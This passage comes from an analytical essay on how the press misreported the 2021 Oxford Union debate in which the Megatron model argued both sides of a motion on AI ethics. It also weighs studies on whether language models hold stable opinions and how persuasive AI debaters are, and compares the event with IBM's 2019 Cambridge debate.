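Saïd Business School's report was blunter, with the subheading "The Megatron Transformer says cancel AI to protect humanity". Neither published speech uses the word "cancel" or mentions protecting humanity. The subheading is the only summary of the debate on the School's *Diploma in AI for Business News*, a page that lists stories about the course. A games website's use of "confessed" is easier to excuse given that the university's own business school had written "cancel AI".

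The write-up contained enough to correct this impression, since it says that the model could "hop enthusiastically onto either side" and calls it "morally agnostic" in the last sentence. Futurism, a technology news site, picked up on this and told readers that many AIs answer differently depending on context and phrasing. But it then mixed up the speeches, giving the tool argument as the model's first answer and saying that a request for the opposing view led to "no AI at all". Both lines come from the speech for the motion, and the story left out the hopeful speech. Stealth Optional also cautioned that such programs are "merely reciting opinions based on learned trends", but only after it had declared Megatron "correct".

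### A checklist for AI journalism

In September 2022 two Princeton computer scientists published *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022). The first pitfall is "attributing agency to AI", which means describing a system as acting without human supervision. 80 Level's "confessed" is a clear example, though the writer later put "thoughts" in inverted commas and so probably had doubts. "Argued" is easier to defend, because it describes the role the organisers gave the model.

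Nerdist's *Megatron Transformer Opines on AI Ethics and Dangers* shows several of the faults. It refers to the model's "deepest thoughts" and repeats the line about forming its own views. The checklist warns against reusing promotional phrases in place of an explanation. The article's pictures show the robot villain Megatron and an android with torn skin, while Felton's article has HAL, the murderous computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Kapoor and Narayanan object to pictures of robots because they suggest that software has a body. Nerdist also says that "no one asked the AI anything about an AI arms race", but nobody outside the project could know that, since the organisers did not publish their prompts. The claim overlooks the people who wrote the prompts, assigned the sides and chose which lines to print, a kind of fault the checklist calls "downplaying human labor".

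The list also includes treating a company's spokespeople, or the researchers who built a tool, as neutral parties. This applies only loosely to the organisers, who had not built Megatron. But they ran the course that the debate advertised, and the School's report ends with a contact for anyone interested in joining it. Almost all the coverage relied solely on the organisers' account.

The checklist has limits as a standard for judging these stories. It appeared nine months after the debate. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, the AI as Normal Technology post that introduced it, drew the pitfalls from more than 50 articles in five large publications, including The New York Times and CNN. A short item on a games website is a different kind of journalism. The two researchers also collected faults in articles and did not test what readers believed, so it is unknown how many people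 took the warning seriously and how many just enjoyed a joke about a computer called Megatron.

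## What the debate was taken to show

People have drawn at least four conclusions from the debate. Much of the press took it to show that an AI had formed an opinion and was warning people. The organisers concluded that AI could debate articulately but had no moral position of its own. Six months later, Connock put forward the more sceptical view that such a program only reworks human writing. Connock's word "gimmick" also suggests a more modest conclusion, that the debate was a good way to teach a class about AI.

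### Did the model have a view?

The strongest argument for taking the warning seriously is that the model had learned from so much text. A person who said AI would never be ethical after reading tens of millions of news articles would be worth listening to. The speech also includes reasons, stated in the first person, and Megatron had no product to sell or career to protect.

But the organisers had asked for a speech on that side. A speech is evidence of a view only if the speaker is more likely to produce it with the view than without it. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

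P(speech | asked for it, holds the view) / P(speech | asked for it, does not hold the view)

and if the ratio is 1, the speech is no evidence at all. Megatron also argued the opposite on request, so it could evidently produce a speech without holding the view in it, which puts the ratio close to 1. The speech for the motion is the better argued of the two, which might raise the ratio a little, but too little of either is in print for this to carry much weight.

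Human debaters also argue for things they don't believe. At the Cambridge Union in 2019, Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning, argued that AI would do more harm than good. Kahn (2019), in *IBM Showcases A.I. That Can Parse Arguments In Cambridge Union Debate*, reports that Lawrence personally thought AI could do "tremendous good". Since debaters can argue a side without revealing their own view, a model's opposite speeches on request don't show that it has no views.

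A better test is to ask the model a question without assigning it a side, then reword the question and change the setting to see whether the answer stays the same. No account of the Oxford debate mentions anyone doing this with Megatron, but researchers have done it with many later models.

### Do models' opinions survive rewording?

Language models often keep the same answer when a question is reworded. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) put 300 moral and other contentious questions to four models, five times each, and then reworded them. All four models kept their usual answer on only 145 questions, but this is a strict standard, because a question failed if a single model changed its answer. If the four were equally steady and changed independently, each would have kept its answer on about 83% of the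 questions (0.83⁴ ≈ 145/300).

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports steadier results on narrower questions, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Four models' answers showed no statistically reliable shift across 262 pairs of original and reworded prompts. Repeating a question also tends to produce the same answer. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), which tested how models judge persuasive replies to online posts, GPT-5.5 gave the same judgment in all three runs about 90% of the time.

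Political questions are harder. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, asking about each in five ways: directly, with an opposing argument, with arguments for both sides, with the question reversed, and in other languages. The model's stance stayed the same in 118 of 216 cases (55%). Grok-3-mini changed its stance on five issues and Mistral-7B on 19. Some of these changes may not be real inconsistencies. One pair of questions was whether the Palestinians are entitled to their land and whether the Israelis are entitled to theirs, and a person could answer yes to both.

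Changing the writing task affects a model's choices more than rewording the prompt does. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between pairs of countries or outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. In the model used to compare the two effects, rewording produced a significant change in 3 of 30 tests, and changing the task did so in 22 of 60. The models' broad priorities changed little across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings of 50 outcomes, from winning money to nuclear war. But some finer choices depended on the task. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for none of them when writing a news article or a Reddit post, or with no task.

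An assigned character can matter even more. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models answered questionnaires about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder while playing people with different levels of symptoms. The character accounted for 92% of the variation in their answers and the choice of model for 0.3%. The questionnaires measured symptoms rather than opinions, but a model in a debate is also playing a kind of character.

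Taking part in a debate can change a model's later answers. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions, and asked for their positions before and after. The share of stated positions that changed ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120B to 55% for GPT-5. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation from asking twice.

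Some later models have fairly stable opinions, in the sense that they give the same answer to a plain question however someone words it. A debate speech is poor evidence of such opinions because it combines an unusual writing task with an assigned role. Stable answers also may not amount to beliefs. Carro and colleagues treat consistency as a sign of belief but call their method relatively weak, and a model might answer consistently just because nearly everyone in its training text agrees.

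### An articulate, "morally agnostic" speaker

Saïd Business School quotes Connock, one of the organisers, predicting that AI would be "a versatile, articulate, morally agnostic participant" in debates for decades. This conclusion fits the evidence better, because Megatron had produced fluent speeches on both sides of an ethical question and, as far as anyone knows, nobody had trained it to prefer either side.

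"Agnostic" is still a slightly odd word for this, because an agnostic declines to take a position and Megatron produced speeches for two positions. A base model can also lean one way because its training text does, which may be why Megatron failed to oppose the motion about data.

The word fits current assistants much less well, because their developers train them further to give particular kinds of answer. Carro and colleagues note that the developers of the models in their debates had used human feedback to encourage honesty and other qualities. Test results also show definite leanings, whatever their cause. All nine models that Alali and colleagues tested supported equal rights for women. DeepSeek, from a Chinese company, consistently supported the Chinese government's positions, while most of the others opposed them.

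A language model that favours one answer can still argue for the other. In debates run by Carro and colleagues, all four models did so, but they won more often when defending the answer they had given beforehand. This may be due as much to the judge as to the debaters. The judge, another language model, picked the same side of a given question about 84% of the time in one of the two debate formats, regardless of who was arguing. If it tended to share the debaters' opinions, they would win more often on the side they favoured without arguing it any better. When a different model compared individual arguments, it rated the ones that went against the debater's earlier answer as clearer and more relevant.

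The "articulate" part of Connock's prediction has held up very well. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran 600 short written debates with 900 people. They gave each person a random topic and side, paired them with GPT-4 or another person, and asked how far they agreed with the proposition before and after the debate. Some opponents also received the person's age, gender, politics and similar details. The odds of winning greater agreement were 81% higher for GPT-4 with these details than for a human opponent without them. This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one 64% of the time (1.81/2.81).

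Without the personal details, GPT-4's advantage was 22% and could easily have been due to chance. The original paper concluded that personalisation made GPT-4 more persuasive, but its comparison of GPT-4 with and without the details contained a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* (2026) that the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.07).

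Newer models have beaten much stronger opponents. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. The debaters shifted ratings by 8.3 points relative to an unrelated chat, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that recent models outperform standard campaign advertisements, whichever side they argue.

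Much of this advantage seems to come from volume. AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The result is therefore hard to apply to Oxford, where a person read out the model's text and nobody in the audience could question it. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

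A persuasive speaker can be wrong, and the people in these conversations were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that the speaker had lied or made things up. An articulate speaker that can take any side is useful in a debate, but the audience can't reliably check its facts just by listening.

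### What Cambridge recorded

A participant in a debate should also give the other speakers something to answer, and the Cambridge Union debate of 21 November 2019 did much better on this than the Oxford debate. IBM's Project Debater opened both sides of the motion "This House believes AI will bring more harm than good", with four minutes for each, and two people then spoke on each side. Its speeches drew on more than 1,100 arguments that IBM had collected from the public through a website. The system sorted 570 as supporting the motion and 511 as opposing it, discarded some as irrelevant, and drew five themes from each set.

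In *Debating with Robots*, Mitchell counted 17 references to the machine by the human speakers in the transcript of the main part of the debate, six of them to specific arguments. In one case, the machine had argued against the motion that AI reduces human error. Sharmila Parmanand, speaking for the motion, replied that AI's reputation for reducing error will itself make biased systems hard to correct, because people assume that mathematics is fair. Nothing published about the Oxford debate shows a student replying to Megatron.

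The Cambridge event also left a record of the machine's mistakes. IBM's lead researcher, Noam Slonim, told Kahn that it had used an argument about bias to support AI and had sometimes repeated itself. Anyone can therefore compare the arguments given to the machine with its speeches, and the speeches with the replies, whereas only extracts of the speeches are available for Oxford.

Cambridge also held a vote, which the side arguing that AI would do more good than harm won narrowly. IBM reported that this side received 51.22% of the vote. KVIA's *IBM computer struggles in Cambridge debate on the dangers of AI*, a copy of a CNN report, rounds this to 51%, and Kahn gives 52.1%, perhaps by swapping two digits of 51.2%. Reported attendance ranges from 300 to about 500. If everyone voted, IBM's percentage means a margin of seven to twelve people.

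The audience voted only once, at the end, so the vote can't show whether the debate changed anyone's mind. Salvi and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people before and after. The result doesn't measure the quality of Project Debater's speeches either, because it spoke for both sides. The motion's time frame was also a little unclear. Gates Cambridge's *Humans and robot to debate the future of AI* (2019), an announcement of the event, limits the motion to the next decade, and Lawrence spoke about the next ten years, but the motion as Mitchell gives it has no time limit. A voter who expected AI to be harmful over the next decade but beneficial over the century could have voted either way.

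### Reworked human writing

Project Debater is also the clearest case of a machine using other people's words. It told the Cambridge audience that its job at IBM was secure, "at least I hope so", which sounds like worry about its future. Slonim explained afterwards that the system selects when to use jokes from a bank, and he told an audience member that it was not conscious.

One can argue that Megatron's speeches show what people tend to write about AI. The model learned only from text, and people wrote nearly all of it. Its line "I've seen it first-hand", for example, is a stock phrase people use.

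Connock said much the same in June 2022, when the diploma course held another debate at the Oxford Union, on the motion that AI would soon create most of the world's content. He said it was important not to claim that AI was "being creative", since it was "merely statistically exploring training datasets". For the debate, a language model produced speeches in the styles of famous writers and Winston Churchill. According to Saïd Business School, the simulated Shakespeare argued both sides in verse.

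This later description differs sharply from the write-up's claim that the model "forms its own views". The news may have influenced the change. That week Google had suspended an engineer who claimed that one of its language systems was sentient, and Connock said that nobody at the major AI companies had told the organisers they believed their own systems were sentient. The later description is more accurate, though a little too dismissive.

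The School's page says that AI merely explores statistics, but it does not apply this point to the earlier debate. It mentions only the speech against AI and presents that speech as the tool's conclusion about its own future.

The simulated Churchill shows how much a speech's label affects whose opinion readers take it to be. He called AI "a very real and present danger to our way of life" and urged people to oppose it before it was too late. This is at least as alarming as anything in Megatron's speech, but hardly anyone would take it for the program's own opinion, because the page presents it as an imitation of Churchill. Megatron was also playing a part, as a speaker for the motion, but this is easier to miss because the part had no famous name.

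The sceptical view is right about these speeches, as far as anyone can tell, but it goes too far if it means that no language model could have a stable opinion because all of them work by statistics. Today's assistants also write by predicting one token after another, and some give the same answer to a moral question however someone words it. People learn most of their arguments from other people, and we don't usually conclude that they have no views. No one has shown how closely Megatron's sentences follow their sources. Someone could search its training text for the speeches' main phrases, but the organisers do not report doing so.

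### A lesson for the class

Connock's "relevant gimmick" seems a fair description of the debate as a teaching exercise. The students were learning how businesses use AI, and a live example is more memorable than a slide. Arguing both sides is also an old way to teach. Mitchell traces it to the Greek teacher Protagoras, who had students practise opposing arguments so that they could judge the strength of each. Watching one program argue for a motion and then against it also shows students, in a few minutes, that fluent and confident text need not have any conviction behind it.

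It is unknown whether the students drew this lesson from the debate. They could hear both speeches, but people outside the room who read only that an AI had warned against itself may have learned the opposite.

Arguing a side may also have influenced the students' own views. In most of the conditions that Salvi and colleagues tested, people ended up closer to the side they had argued, although the researchers had assigned it at random. If the same happened in Oxford, students who spoke for the motion may have become a bit more pessimistic about AI because of their own speeches.
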